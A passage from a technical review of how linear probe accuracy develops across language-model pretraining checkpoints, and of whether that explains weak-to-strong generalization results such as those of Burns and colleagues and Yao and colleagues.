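Here ε is random noise with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for every entry of the activation x, and A is the accuracy of the already trained probe on the noisy test activations. A low σ* means a fragile representation. The main experiment used seven noise levels, from 0.1 to 100.

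Critical noise depends on how far the examples are from the probe's boundary. Noise with standard deviation σ leaves an example at distance m on the correct side with probability Φ(m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. If every example were at distance 1, accuracy would drop to 60% at σ ≈ 3.9. But the reported critical noise would be 10, because accuracy is still 63% at σ = 3 and the next level tried is 10. Small differences in critical noise can therefore come from rounding.

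Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, the average critical noise over all layers fell from 18.3 to 4.7, although accuracy barely changed. At step 36,000, critical noise was 10 in the late layers and 1.4 in the early ones. The representation seemed to grow more fragile during training, especially in the early layers.

Most of this was an effect of activation size. The root mean square (RMS) of a layer's activations, which is the typical size of an entry, grows about eightfold with depth, from 0.13 in early layers to 1.0 in late ones. If a later layer held the same activations as an earlier one multiplied by 8, every example would be 8 times as far from the boundary and the critical noise would be 8 times as high, even though nothing about the concept had changed.

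The correction is to divide each layer's activations by their RMS, retrain the probe and then add the noise. This is equivalent to using

normalized critical noise = σ* / RMS

After this correction, late layers tolerated about twice as much noise as early ones, down from seven times as much. At 8 of the 37 checkpoints, the order of early, middle and late layers no longer held. The average also no longer declined during training, but rose from 13.8 to 15.0.

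It is safer to correct for activation size when comparing checkpoints as well as layers. Reblitz-Richardson treats activation size as a problem only for comparing layers, and considers uncorrected values safe for comparing checkpoints at a fixed layer. In the results above, however, the uncorrected average over the same 16 layers fell by three-quarters during training. Adjusting for activation size at each checkpoint removed the fall, so activation size must also have changed during training.

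Even normalized values aren't fully comparable, because the way activations are spread across directions also changes during pretraining. Li and colleagues measured how many directions the last layer's activations effectively occupy in OLMo and Pythia models. The number fell sharply at the start of pretraining, grew two- to threefold, then shrank again. Noise of equal size in every direction can affect a probe differently in each of these phases, even if the RMS stays the same.

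The best remaining evidence for fragility comes from an experiment in which Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the step-1,000 checkpoint on moral stories, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on Darwin's writing. Probe accuracy ended at 74% to 75% in all three cases, but normalized critical noise was 1.37 after the repeated statements, and 1.75 and 1.87 after the other two. However, the 95% interval for the difference between stories and statements barely excludes zero, running from 0.01 to 0.91. When probe accuracy has levelled off near 100%, using harder examples is probably a better way to compare checkpoints than measuring fragility.

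### Readable information and wrong answers

A concept can become linearly accessible well before it affects the model's answers. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied sentence openings such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the next word should be "are", not "is". By step 512 of Pythia-6.9B's pretraining, a probe on the final activation could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly, while the model's choice between the two verb forms was at chance.

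One reason is that the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activation into scores for each token, is still being learned. In the Pythia models, it changes most between steps 512 and 1,600. He et al. tested its effect by pretraining small models that differed only in how fast they learned this matrix. When they learned it faster, their outputs caught up with the probes sooner, and the final loss was nearly the same.

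But the unembedding matrices from other intermediate checkpoints also did no better than chance on Pythia-6.9B's activations from step 512, so slow learning in the unembedding matrix can't be the whole explanation. The activations must have encoded the distinction along a direction that none of those matrices used for these verbs.

Other studies have found similar gaps. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), a probe located a signal injected into a 32B model with 98.3% accuracy after 8.4 billion training tokens, when the model's own answers were still at chance. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports that probes also succeeded before the models' own answers did in small models, on all eight of its tasks.

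*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* follows such a gap to the end of pretraining. Each prompt pairs six items with six words, as in "lock: balance", adds distracting text, and then asks for the word paired with one of the items. The study ran 400 of these prompts through Pythia-1.4B at each of four checkpoints and looked at the ones the model answered wrongly.

| Step | Wrong answers | Probe correct | Share | Probe correct and model gives the right word a probability of at least 1/6 |
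|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 330 | 75 | 23% | 11 |
| 8,000 | 321 | 74 | 23% | 10 |
| 32,000 | 306 | 156 | 51% | 22 |
| 143,000 | 272 | 225 | 83% | 78 |

Guessing at random among the six words would be correct 17% of the time. The number of wrong answers for which the probe was correct tripled while the total number of wrong answers fell, so the share didn't rise only because other kinds of error disappeared. By the end of pretraining, the right word was linearly accessible in most cases where the model gave the wrong one.

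The table can't show what happened to any particular prompt, because the saved results don't identify the prompts. The probe's layer was chosen separately at each checkpoint. The table also doesn't show that the model loses the information on the way to its output. The paper gives a counterexample in which the answer Z is 0 or 1, and the model's scores for the two options are 0 and Z − 2. The second score is always negative, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong whenever Z is 1. But the second score still reveals the right answer, because it is −2 when Z is 0 and −1 when Z is 1. So when the probe is right and the model's answer is wrong, the scores may still contain all the information.

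The paper tests this by training one classifier on the final activation and another on the model's scores for the candidate words. At the last checkpoint, there was no detectable difference between the two classifiers on the model's wrong answers. But they were only 14% and 18% accurate on a new prompt format, about the same as guessing among the six words, so the test had little chance of detecting a difference.

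A steering experiment shows that the right signal could correct most of the model's wrong answers fairly early in pretraining. At step 8,000, pushing the activations towards the correct word fixed 239 of 298 wrong answers. Pushing them towards the probe's choice fixed only 56, presumably in part because the probe was still often wrong. At the last checkpoint, pushing towards the correct word fixed 241 of 271 wrong answers, and pushing towards the probe's choice fixed 174.

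### Choosing checkpoints to compare

A checkpoint from step 0, before any training, is a useful control. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested four kinds of truth probe at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. With random weights, their AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. But probes can sometimes beat chance on a random network, because random weights still turn different inputs into different activations. At step 0, the probe for injected signals was 37% accurate, compared with 11% for shuffled labels, and the probe for single moral words was 59% accurate. The gain from pretraining is therefore the improvement over step 0, which may be smaller than the improvement over chance.

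The probe needs retraining at every checkpoint because the direction that represents a concept can change during training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* followed a model through reinforcement learning on code. The accuracy of a probe trained only at the start fell from 86% to 71%, while that of retrained probes fell to 79%, so about half of the apparent loss came from using an outdated probe.

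Neighbouring checkpoints can also behave very differently. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo-3 32B sums whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by one whose answer wasn't 4. The model answered the last sum correctly 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, never after 2.19 trillion, and 82% of the time after 2.21 trillion. They saw similar swings when models had to judge statements that sound false but are true, while results on ordinary benchmarks were stable.

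These changes in behaviour occurred under deliberately misleading prompts, and linear accessibility may be steadier. Still, one early and one late checkpoint are not enough to establish a trend. Probing several neighbouring checkpoints at each stage and reporting their spread is better. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten pretraining runs with different random seeds at each of five model sizes, so experimenters can also check whether a curve is specific to one run.

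The learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights, makes training lengths harder to compare. In Pythia, it falls gradually over the whole run to 10% of its peak. A checkpoint from halfway through differs from a finished model trained on half as many tokens, because the finished model's learning rate would already have come down. A gain late in the run could come from the extra tokens or from the lower rate. Comparing models of different sizes at the same step avoids this problem, since they share the schedule.

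Some newer runs keep the learning rate constant and lower it only at the end. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) lists comparing checkpoints as one reason for doing so. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) recommends this kind of schedule for scaling studies, because one long run per model size can then supply several training lengths, with a short decay at the end of each.

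### Size, tokens and compute

The early plateau in OLMo-2 1B is compatible with the size laws, under which probe error keeps falling as finished models get larger, because the level at which accuracy stops improving with training may depend on the model's size. The plateau may also be less flat than it looks. The test set for single moral words had about 96 sentences, so the rise from 94.2% to 95.3% amounts to roughly one sentence. In Wu and Wei's one-layer results for truth, error fell by 18% with each doubling of model size. If each doubling of training tokens had the same effect here, accuracy would have reached about 97% by step 36,000, and the difference could easily go undetected in a test this small.

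Compute alone doesn't determine accessibility. In the word-pairing task, longer training clearly raised probe accuracy only in the Pythia models with at least 1 billion parameters. We can compare two of these models using the approximation of 6 × parameters × tokens, which *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (2024) also applies to Pythia:

| Model | Tokens | Compute | Probe accuracy |
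|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, step 143,000 | 300 billion | 7.4 × 10²⁰ | At most 15% at any checkpoint |
| Pythia-1.4B, step 32,000 | 67 billion | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 51% on wrong answers |

The larger model did much better with about a quarter less compute. The two accuracies come from different experiments, but the gap is probably too large for this to matter. For this task, more training did not make up for a model that was too small.

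Facts may work differently. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied relations such as the one between a country and its largest city. They tested whether a linear map could replace the model's computation from the subject to the answer, rather than training a probe. They counted a relation as almost perfectly linear if using this map to edit the subject's activation changed the model's answer as intended more than 90% of the time.

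Relations tended to pass this test once their subjects and answers had appeared together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. It didn't matter whether the model reached that number early or late in pretraining. If a typical pair from some relation appears together 100 times per 100 billion tokens, the 7B model would need 1 trillion tokens and the 1B model 4 trillion. The smaller model would then reach its threshold with a little over half the compute. Merullo and colleagues caution that they can't draw conclusions about size from the three models they tested. If the pattern holds, though, longer training can make up for smaller size on facts that appear often enough.

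To measure both effects together, an experimenter could probe several sizes at several checkpoints and extend the size law with a term for training tokens:

log E = a − α log N − β log T

Here E is the probe error, N the number of parameters, T the number of training tokens, and a, α and β are constants to fit. If α and β are equal, the error depends only on the product N × T, and therefore only on compute. If β is close to zero, training on more tokens barely reduces the error, though a larger model may still reduce it. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, for example, four times the compute would cut the error by 34% if all of it went into a larger model, and by 13% if all of it went into more tokens.

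The word-pairing results suggest adding a term, −γ log N log T, to the formula, because larger models may gain more from each additional token. The formula can't describe models that are still at chance, so those should be left out of the fit and reported separately.

Five Pythia sizes with eight checkpoints each would give 40 points without any new pretraining. Each point needs the same test examples, the same rule for choosing a layer, and enough labels for the smallest models. The test set probably needs thousands of examples, because the interesting changes in error may be well under one percentage point. The best check would be to fit the formula without the largest model and the last checkpoints, then predict their results.

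Studies of pretraining loss disagree somewhat about how much intermediate checkpoints help with such fits. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) recommends including them and found that they predict losses well. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) found that they sometimes but not reliably make the fit more stable, depending on other choices in the analysis. It also tried leaving out the first 10%, 20% or 50% of training. For probes, the first few thousand steps may follow a different curve from the rest, as in the two-phase toy model, where truth became readable only well after the model had memorized the facts. An experimenter should therefore check whether α and β change when the fit leaves out the earliest checkpoints.

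## What larger students do with weak labels

If accessibility helps students, its rise with model size should affect what students learn from weak labels. The main evidence on size still comes from Burns and colleagues, who used base models from the GPT-4 family as supervisors and students. These models share an architecture and pretraining data, and their pretraining compute spans seven orders of magnitude. Burns and colleagues report size only as compute, so their results can't separate the effect of more parameters from that of more training tokens.

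### Three kinds of task

For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues converted 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment into yes-or-no questions. The supervisor trained on half of each dataset, then estimated the probability of each answer to the questions in the other half. The student trained on those probabilities for two passes through the data, with a new linear classifier in place of its unembedding matrix.

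In the chess puzzles, the student had to name the best next move, and its labels were the supervisor's most likely moves. In reward modelling, the student had to predict which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. Developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

| Task | PGR as the student grows | Size of PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Rises | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students |
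| Chess | Falls | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when the two models are close in size |
| Reward modelling | Stays roughly constant | About 10%, and almost never above 20% |

Nearly all students beat their supervisors, but only on the language tasks did larger ones recover more of the gap.

PGR can fall simply because the ceiling rises, but in chess the students themselves gained little from being larger. When the smallest models supervised them, students of every size were about equally accurate. Some large students did worse than the same models without fine-tuning. The models had seen many chess games in pretraining, so training on weak labels apparently suppressed knowledge they already had.

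Burns and colleagues used the weakest model's labels to train a slightly larger model, which then labelled new puzzles for the next, and so on up to the largest student. With two intermediate models, PGR on the puzzles improved and accuracy kept rising with student size. The same procedure helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

The chess results therefore count against any general rule that larger students make better use of weak labels. They don't clearly count against the accessibility explanation, because the published probe results cover only language tasks, and the best move may not have been linearly accessible in the larger models.

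### Larger students copy fewer mistakes

A student can fall short of its ceiling by copying the supervisor's mistakes or by making its own. Suppose that on a yes-or-no task the supervisor is right on a share s of the questions. The student answers a share a of those correctly, and copies a share c of the supervisor's mistakes. Then

student accuracy = s·a + (1 − s)(1 − c)

agreement with supervisor = s·a + (1 − s)·c

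With s = 0.70 and a = 0.95, two students might compare like this:

| | Mistakes copied | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller student | 60% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| Larger student | 40% | 84.5% | 78.5% |

A perfect student would agree with this supervisor 70% of the time, so any agreement above 70% means the student copies some mistakes. Burns and colleagues often found agreement above the supervisor's accuracy, but agreement fell as students got larger, especially on the questions the supervisor got wrong. This is surprising because the training rewards imitation and a larger model has more capacity to fit the supervisor's labels.

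However, copying fewer mistakes is partly the same result as giving more correct answers, because a student that disagrees with a wrong label on a yes-or-no question must be right. In chess, agreement also fell with student size, but PGR didn't improve, because a student can reject a bad move and choose another bad one.

Large students learn the supervisor's mistakes if training continues. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell, sometimes well before the end of the first pass through the data. On language tasks, stopping each student at its most accurate point would have given a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. Finding that point requires correct labels, so this isn't a usable method.

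How much a student copies its supervisor's mistakes also depends on how predictable they are. Burns and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers on one model's activations for science questions. When the supervisor could read only some entries of each activation, and the student could read those entries and others, the student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes and hardly improved on it. When they replaced those mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

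In a more extreme test, they added the supervisor's verdict to each prompt, as in "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%. The questions were the same, and the student probably represented the correct answers about as well as before, but it could now match the weak labels more easily by copying the verdict in the prompt.

The *confidence loss* works in the opposite direction, by rewarding the student for keeping its own answers:

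loss = (1 − α) · CE(prediction, weak label) + α · CE(prediction, rounded prediction)

CE is cross-entropy, the loss used in logistic regression, and the rounded prediction is the student's own answer converted to a definite yes or no. The weight α starts at zero and rises to 0.75 for the largest students. This method raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The student's own answers add no new information about the task, so it must already have been capable of much of what it failed to show after ordinary training. The method was slightly worse than ordinary training for small students.

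### Replications on open models

Researchers have reproduced the basic result on open models but have tested the size trend much less. In 2024, Scherlis and colleagues at EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B on 25 datasets. On four of them, the supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect. The student beat its supervisor on the other 21. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of those 21, which is weak evidence of a benefit. Burns and colleagues had also found that it had little effect at roughly these sizes.

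In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the language tasks, using a version of the confidence loss. Average accuracy was 79.2% for the supervisors, 82.5% for the students and 86.3% for the ceiling models, so the students recovered about 46% of the gap. Where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model was right, students gave the right answer 71.9% of the time and copied the supervisor's mistake the other 28.1%. All the students had 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is too narrow a range to show a size trend.

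*EnsemW2S* (2025) covers a wider range by pairing Pythia models of several sizes. Its method of combining several weak supervisors improved on the usual single supervisor, except where the models were too small to learn the task. This compares methods, so it doesn't show whether larger students recover more with ordinary weak labels. When the supervisor and student are close in ability, the supervisor may also score above the ceiling, and *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) notes that PGR is then invalid.

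*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) compared students of different sizes on exam questions, training them on weak labels, correct labels or both. With 256 or 1,024 correct labels, Llama 3 70B showed most of its knowledge, but the 8B model did not do so reliably. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with only ten examples, though its earlier chat training may have helped. These results match the finding that probes need fewer labels on larger models, but they come from only three students trained on correct labels.

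Results on human preferences were also poor in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to supervise a 4-billion-parameter one in predicting which chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best PGR they reached was 23%.

AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem and reached a PGR of 97% within five days, so the low PGR from ordinary training did not reflect a limit on what this student could learn. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code. Another of their methods, which had reached 78% on the small models, improved Claude Sonnet 4 by only half a point, within the noise.

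Two of the agents' methods used the student's activations from before it was trained on the weak labels. One reached 93%, partly by using contrast-consistent search to decide which weak labels to trust. This technique uses no labels to find a direction in the activations that may represent truth. The other method reached 75% after keeping the half of the examples that scored best on several measures, including how well a linear classifier could predict the weak label from the activations. Both methods combined several techniques, so the scores don't show how much the activations contributed.

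All these students had been pretrained, and the effect seems to depend on that. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that students starting from very early checkpoints failed to beat their supervisors. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), students learned from smaller models during pretraining, and the larger students benefited less on text like their training data. An 8-billion-parameter student got worse at predicting such text, although learning from smaller models still helped with other text and with later tasks.

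### Probing a student before and after weak training

Burns and colleagues also tested whether training on weak labels changes how well a linear probe can read the correct answer from the student's activations. They first trained a probe on the pretrained student's final activations, using correct labels. It averaged 72% accuracy on some of the language tasks, while fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. The model could therefore learn to perform 10 percentage points better than a linear probe on its last layer.

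They then fine-tuned another copy of the model on weak labels, froze it, and trained a new probe on its final activations with correct labels. This probe reached 78%, which closes 60% of the difference:

(78 − 72) / (82 − 72) = 0.60

So training on imperfect labels had made the correct answers more linearly accessible. Burns and colleagues compare this with 2023 work by Kirichenko and colleagues, in which models trained on biased labels gave biased answers but still had a strongly linear representation of the intended concept.

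Some of the gain is almost automatic, because the fine-tuned student's own answer comes from a linear classifier on its final activation. With enough labels, a new probe can learn the same weights and do at least about as well. If weak training had brought the student's own accuracy to 75%, for example, the probe's accuracy should have risen from 72% to at least about 75%. Comparing the new probe with the student's own answers is more informative, and the probe was noticeably more accurate. A linear classifier could therefore get better answers from the final activations than the student gave, presumably because the student's output classifier had learned some of the supervisor's mistakes.

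This suggests training on many weak labels first, then fitting only a probe on a small set of correct ones. But the 78% doesn't measure what weak supervision can achieve alone, because the probe was trained on correct labels.

The experiment also doesn't show where the gain came from, because it measured only the final activations. Before weak training, the answer might already have been as readable in a middle layer as it later became in the last one. Training could then have carried the answer to the last layer without making it more readable in the model as a whole. In Wu and Wei's study of truth, readability fell much more between the best layer and the last in the smallest Qwen2.5 model than in the largest. If weak training mainly repairs that loss, the probe should improve more in small students.

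This prediction can't be tested with the published figures, because they are averages over tasks with no breakdown by student size. In a separate experiment, Burns and colleagues plotted probe accuracy against student compute, but only for models whose activations stayed fixed.

In that experiment, they froze both supervisor and student and trained only a linear classifier on each. Students still tended to beat their supervisors, and the pattern of results was much the same as with fine-tuning, though accuracy was lower. A frozen student's activations can't change, so a student can improve on its labels without weak training making the concept more accessible.

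A version with image models shows how the choice of measure affects the conclusion. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. The students were linear classifiers on two frozen models that had never trained on image labels:

| Frozen model | Accuracy with correct labels | Accuracy with weak labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.7% | 60.7% | 58% |
| ViT-B/8 | 74.9% | 64.2% | 42% |

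Here the accuracy with correct labels is a measure of linear accessibility. The categories were more accessible in ViT-B/8, and it learned more from the same weak labels, but it recovered a smaller share of its larger gap. Two models with different architectures can't establish a trend, but they show that a model with more accessible concepts can be a better student and still have a lower PGR.

Frozen activations were less useful in the replication by Scherlis and colleagues at EleutherAI. Probes trained on weak labels at layer 16 of Llama 3 8B sometimes beat the fine-tuned student, but did poorly on many datasets. Probes on layers near the start and end were, if anything, slightly worse. Using the probes to correct or remove doubtful labels before fine-tuning did not consistently help either. Linear accessibility in a middle layer is therefore not enough to make a probe trained on weak labels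 a good substitute for fine-tuning.

### Attempts to raise salience

If salience helps students, making a concept more prominent before weak training should raise PGR. Burns and colleagues tested this in reward modelling. They first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies in their dataset, without showing it which replies people preferred, and then trained it on weak labels as usual. PGR rose by about 10–20%. When they also stopped training at the point where the student did best against correct labels, PGR reached 30–40%, close to the results on the other tasks.

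They gave the ceiling model the same extra training, so the improvement doesn't come from comparing a better-prepared student with an old ceiling. PGR also improved when the supervisor received the extra training. But some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the student may have learned about good replies from the text. They also don't report whether human preferences became more linearly accessible. The result fits the salience explanation, but it also fits the possibility that the student simply became more familiar with this kind of conversation.

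Prompting is another way to make a task prominent. Mallen and Belrose put two examples with weak labels before each question and then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B as usual. With a budget that paid for about 650 weak labels, accuracy rose from 70% to 75%. With other budgets, the gain was between zero and three points. Weak and correct labels in the prompt worked about equally well, so the examples probably helped by showing the student what the task was. Mallen and Belrose attribute the gain to salience, but they did not measure salience.

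The largest models may need little such help. Burns and colleagues found that prompting with five correctly labelled examples worked poorly for most model sizes, but for the largest models it came close to full fine-tuning on many tasks. This is some evidence that these tasks were already salient in the largest students. But similar questions may have appeared in the pretraining text, and a future student might not have that advantage on problems that people can't solve.

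In a later before-and-after comparison, Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2024, *Explanation, Debate, Align*) report that linear probes for several language concepts, including sentiment and intent, improved after weak training. The result adds very little because they give neither the layer they probed nor the probes' accuracies.

They also say that they used OpenAI's API to replace the output layers of models from the GPT-4 family, although Mallen and Belrose could not add a new output classifier through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Several of their main results match those of Burns and colleagues, including the rise in median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Both points are reasons not to count their work as an independent replication.

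A better measurement would probe every layer of several student sizes before and after weak training, using the same correctly labelled examples each time. It would also include two control students, one trained on the same questions with shuffled labels and one trained only to predict the questions' text. If probe performance at the best layer improved much more after training on weak labels than in either control, the weak labels would have made the concept more accessible. If performance improved only at the last layer, weak training would mainly have made an already readable concept readable closer to the output.

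## Testing whether accessibility explains the better students

The accessibility explanation combines three testable claims: larger or longer-trained models represent concepts more accessibly, imperfect labels are enough to single out an accessible concept, and this is why larger students do better.

| Claim | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale raises accessibility | Probe error falls with size and with pretraining | Probe error stays flat on a task where larger students do better |
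| Weak labels can single out an accessible concept | Among students of one size with the same supervisor, those with lower probe error learn more | Students with very different probe errors do equally well |
| This is why larger students do better | Students of different sizes do equally well if their probe errors match | The larger student still does better |

There is good evidence that scale makes truth more accessible, but the evidence for other concepts is patchier. Most of the evidence below is about whether labels can single out an accessible concept. No published study seems to have compared students of different sizes that have the same probe error.

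### Learning from correct labels

In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) studied a case where all the labels are correct. They took relations that models already know, such as the one between a place and its continent, and gave each answer an arbitrary new label. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned a model on the new labels for some places, without explaining the rule, and tested it on others. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris should answer "crab" for Munich only if it has connected the label with the continent.

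Before fine-tuning, they measured how well a linear probe could read the original answer from the activation at the end of the place's name, for 70 relations in 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Within each model, the probe's score correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with the fine-tuned model's accuracy on new subjects. Each correlation compares relations within a single model, so differences in model size or length of pretraining cannot produce it.

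The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze controlled for how well the model recalled the original relation, how many answers and training subjects the relation had, and how often the subjects appeared in pretraining text. Knowing some relations better than others therefore doesn't fully explain it. The models' mistakes were also consistent with the correlation. When a model mislabeled a subject, for example by giving Munich the label for Asia, the wrong answer was more often among the probe's top answers for that subject than among the pretrained model's own.

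This is strong evidence that fine-tuning generalizes better when the relevant knowledge is linearly readable. But the training data for these models contained no supervisor's mistakes that they could have learned instead. A small experiment in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) does include a competing pattern, because the colour of the dogs and cats in its pictures also predicted the label. An image classifier without pretraining relied on colour, while a pretrained copy relied more on the animal. However, the pretraining images were labelled and included dogs and cats, so the pretrained copy had already been trained on much of the task.

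### Students from hundreds of checkpoints

Yao and colleagues come closest to testing the explanation with real weak labels. They trained students from 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 checkpoints of OLMo-7B to predict which of two replies is better, using one dataset on helpfulness and another on harmlessness. The supervisors were models with about 1 billion parameters, such as Pythia-1B. Each dataset had 4,000 examples with correct labels, 4,000 for the supervisor to label and 4,000 for testing. Each student trained on its weak labels once, and the published curves are averages over five random seeds.

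Student accuracy was poor at the earliest checkpoints, then rose before levelling off, with some fluctuation. Students trained from roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints failed to beat their supervisor. The student's size and supervisor stay the same along each curve, so the rise must come from the student's pretraining.

Yao and colleagues also trained linear probes on every layer of the checkpoints, and mainly report the final layer. Over the first 50 checkpoints, they compared the probe's accuracy with the evaluation loss, which measures how badly a checkpoint predicts text, as predictors of student accuracy:

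| Student and dataset | R², probe | R², loss | Rank correlation, probe | Rank correlation, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.662 | 0.370 | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.898 | 0.261 | 0.76 | −0.62 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.440 | 0.448 | 0.66 | −0.49 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.560 | 0.349 | 0.39 | −0.47 |

The correlations with loss are negative because a lower loss is better. Yao and colleagues conclude that the probe is a substantially better predictor than loss. That holds for Pythia on both measures, but for OLMo the better predictor depends on the measure, since loss has a slightly higher R² for helpfulness and a stronger rank correlation for harmlessness.

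### Two curves that rise together

Almost anything a model learns early in pretraining would correlate with student accuracy over these checkpoints. For example, the accuracy of a probe for whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural might improve quickly and then level off. It would probably correlate with the student's accuracy, although grammatical number has little to do with helpfulness.

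The spacing of Pythia's checkpoints makes this problem worse. They come from step 0, from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then from every 1,000th step. The first 50 therefore end at step 39,000, and 11 of them come from the first 0.4% of pretraining. If the probe and the student both had 50% accuracy at those 11 checkpoints, and their accuracies at the other 39 varied independently around 65% with a standard deviation of 3 points, R² would still be about 0.72.

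Neighbouring checkpoints also resemble each other, because each one is the previous one with a little more training. The p-values that Yao and colleagues report for the probe, the smallest of which is about 10⁻²⁵, are the ones that 50 independent checkpoints would give. A common correction is

effective number ≈ n(1 − r₁r₂) / (1 + r₁r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations between neighbouring values on each curve. If both were 0.9, 50 checkpoints would be worth about five independent ones. An R² of 0.44 from five points would be unremarkable, while one of 0.90 would still be fairly convincing. The correction is rough, since it assumes that neither curve has an overall trend, but it shows how little the p-values mean.

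The later checkpoints offer a fairer test because once both curves have levelled off, their shared rise can't produce a correlation. An experimenter could then check whether checkpoints with unusually good probes also make unusually good students. During the rise, an experimenter could correlate the changes from one checkpoint to the next, or check whether a probe for an unrelated concept predicts student accuracy just as well. Yao and colleagues report correlations only for the first 50 checkpoints. All their students have about 7 billion parameters, so the results concern training length and can't show why larger students do better.

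### Was the student frozen?

The value of the correlation also depends on which of the student's weights Yao and colleagues trained, and their paper is inconsistent about this. In the main text, they describe a linear classifier on a frozen model. In the appendix, they say that they fine-tuned the students, and they call weak-to-strong training a "non-linear" kind of probing, which doesn't describe a linear classifier on fixed activations. They also mention months of computation, which seems a lot for frozen models, since these have to process each example only once per checkpoint. These details suggest full fine-tuning but don't prove it.

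If the models were frozen, the student and the probe would both be linear classifiers on the same final activations. The main difference would be that the student was trained on weak labels and the probe on correct ones. When preferences aren't readable from those activations, neither classifier can do well, so some correlation between their accuracies is almost guaranteed. The probe's accuracy would then be little more than another estimate of the strong ceiling.

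The correlation would be more informative with full fine-tuning. The student could learn to use information from earlier layers, or information that wasn't linearly readable, so it might do well even if a probe at the last layer did poorly. Repeating the experiment on a few dozen checkpoints, with and without full fine-tuning, would show how much of the correlation depends on the training method.

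### Pretraining as a warm start

Yao and colleagues also have a theory of why pretraining helps. Its inputs are random vectors x that vary more along one direction, v, than along any other. The correct label is

y = f(v*·x)

where v* is the true direction and f is a curved function, such as z³ − 3z. The supervisor uses the same function with a direction some way off v*. The student also has a direction, w, and training on the supervisor's labels adjusts it. Pretraining consists of finding the direction along which the inputs vary most and using it as the student's starting point.

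Without pretraining, w starts in a random direction, so its overlap with v* is only about 1/√d in d dimensions. The theory assumes that f has no simple trend for training to follow, so a number of examples proportional to d isn't enough to find v*, even if every label is correct.

If w starts close enough to v*, training on weak labels can improve it. Near v*, the gradient ∇L of the loss on weak labels satisfies

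∇L·(w − v*) ≥ μ‖w − v*‖² − φ‖w − v*‖

Here μ is the strength of the pull towards the truth, and φ is an upper bound on the bias from the supervisor's mistakes. The pull is guaranteed to outweigh this bias while the student's distance from v* is greater than φ/μ. For example, with μ = 0.5 and φ = 0.2, small enough training steps would keep moving the student closer to v* until the distance was 0.4. Within that distance, the bias can cancel the pull, so the student can stop improving before it reaches v*.

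The proof guarantees this only for students that start within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the truth for the three functions the paper works out. But in simulations with a supervisor 60 degrees from the truth, a student that started about 66 degrees away still ended up closer than its supervisor, provided the learning rate was suitable. Very long training moved students back towards the supervisor's level, which resembles the overfitting Burns and colleagues saw.

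The theory supports prominence as an explanation more than it supports linear accessibility. Its assumptions about f imply that no linear function of x correlates with the label. Pretraining changes only the student's starting direction, not x, so a linear probe on x would do equally badly before and after. The student succeeds because the true direction is close to the one along which the inputs vary most. A linear probe can decode a concept that is not prominent in this way.

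### What the supervisor contributes

Students with equally accessible concepts can learn very different amounts from the same labels. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give an example that is easy to extend. The correct answer is a number y with a variance of 1. The supervisor sees only a mixture of y and an unrelated factor ζ, and in one version the best labels it can produce are

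0.6y + 0.49ζ

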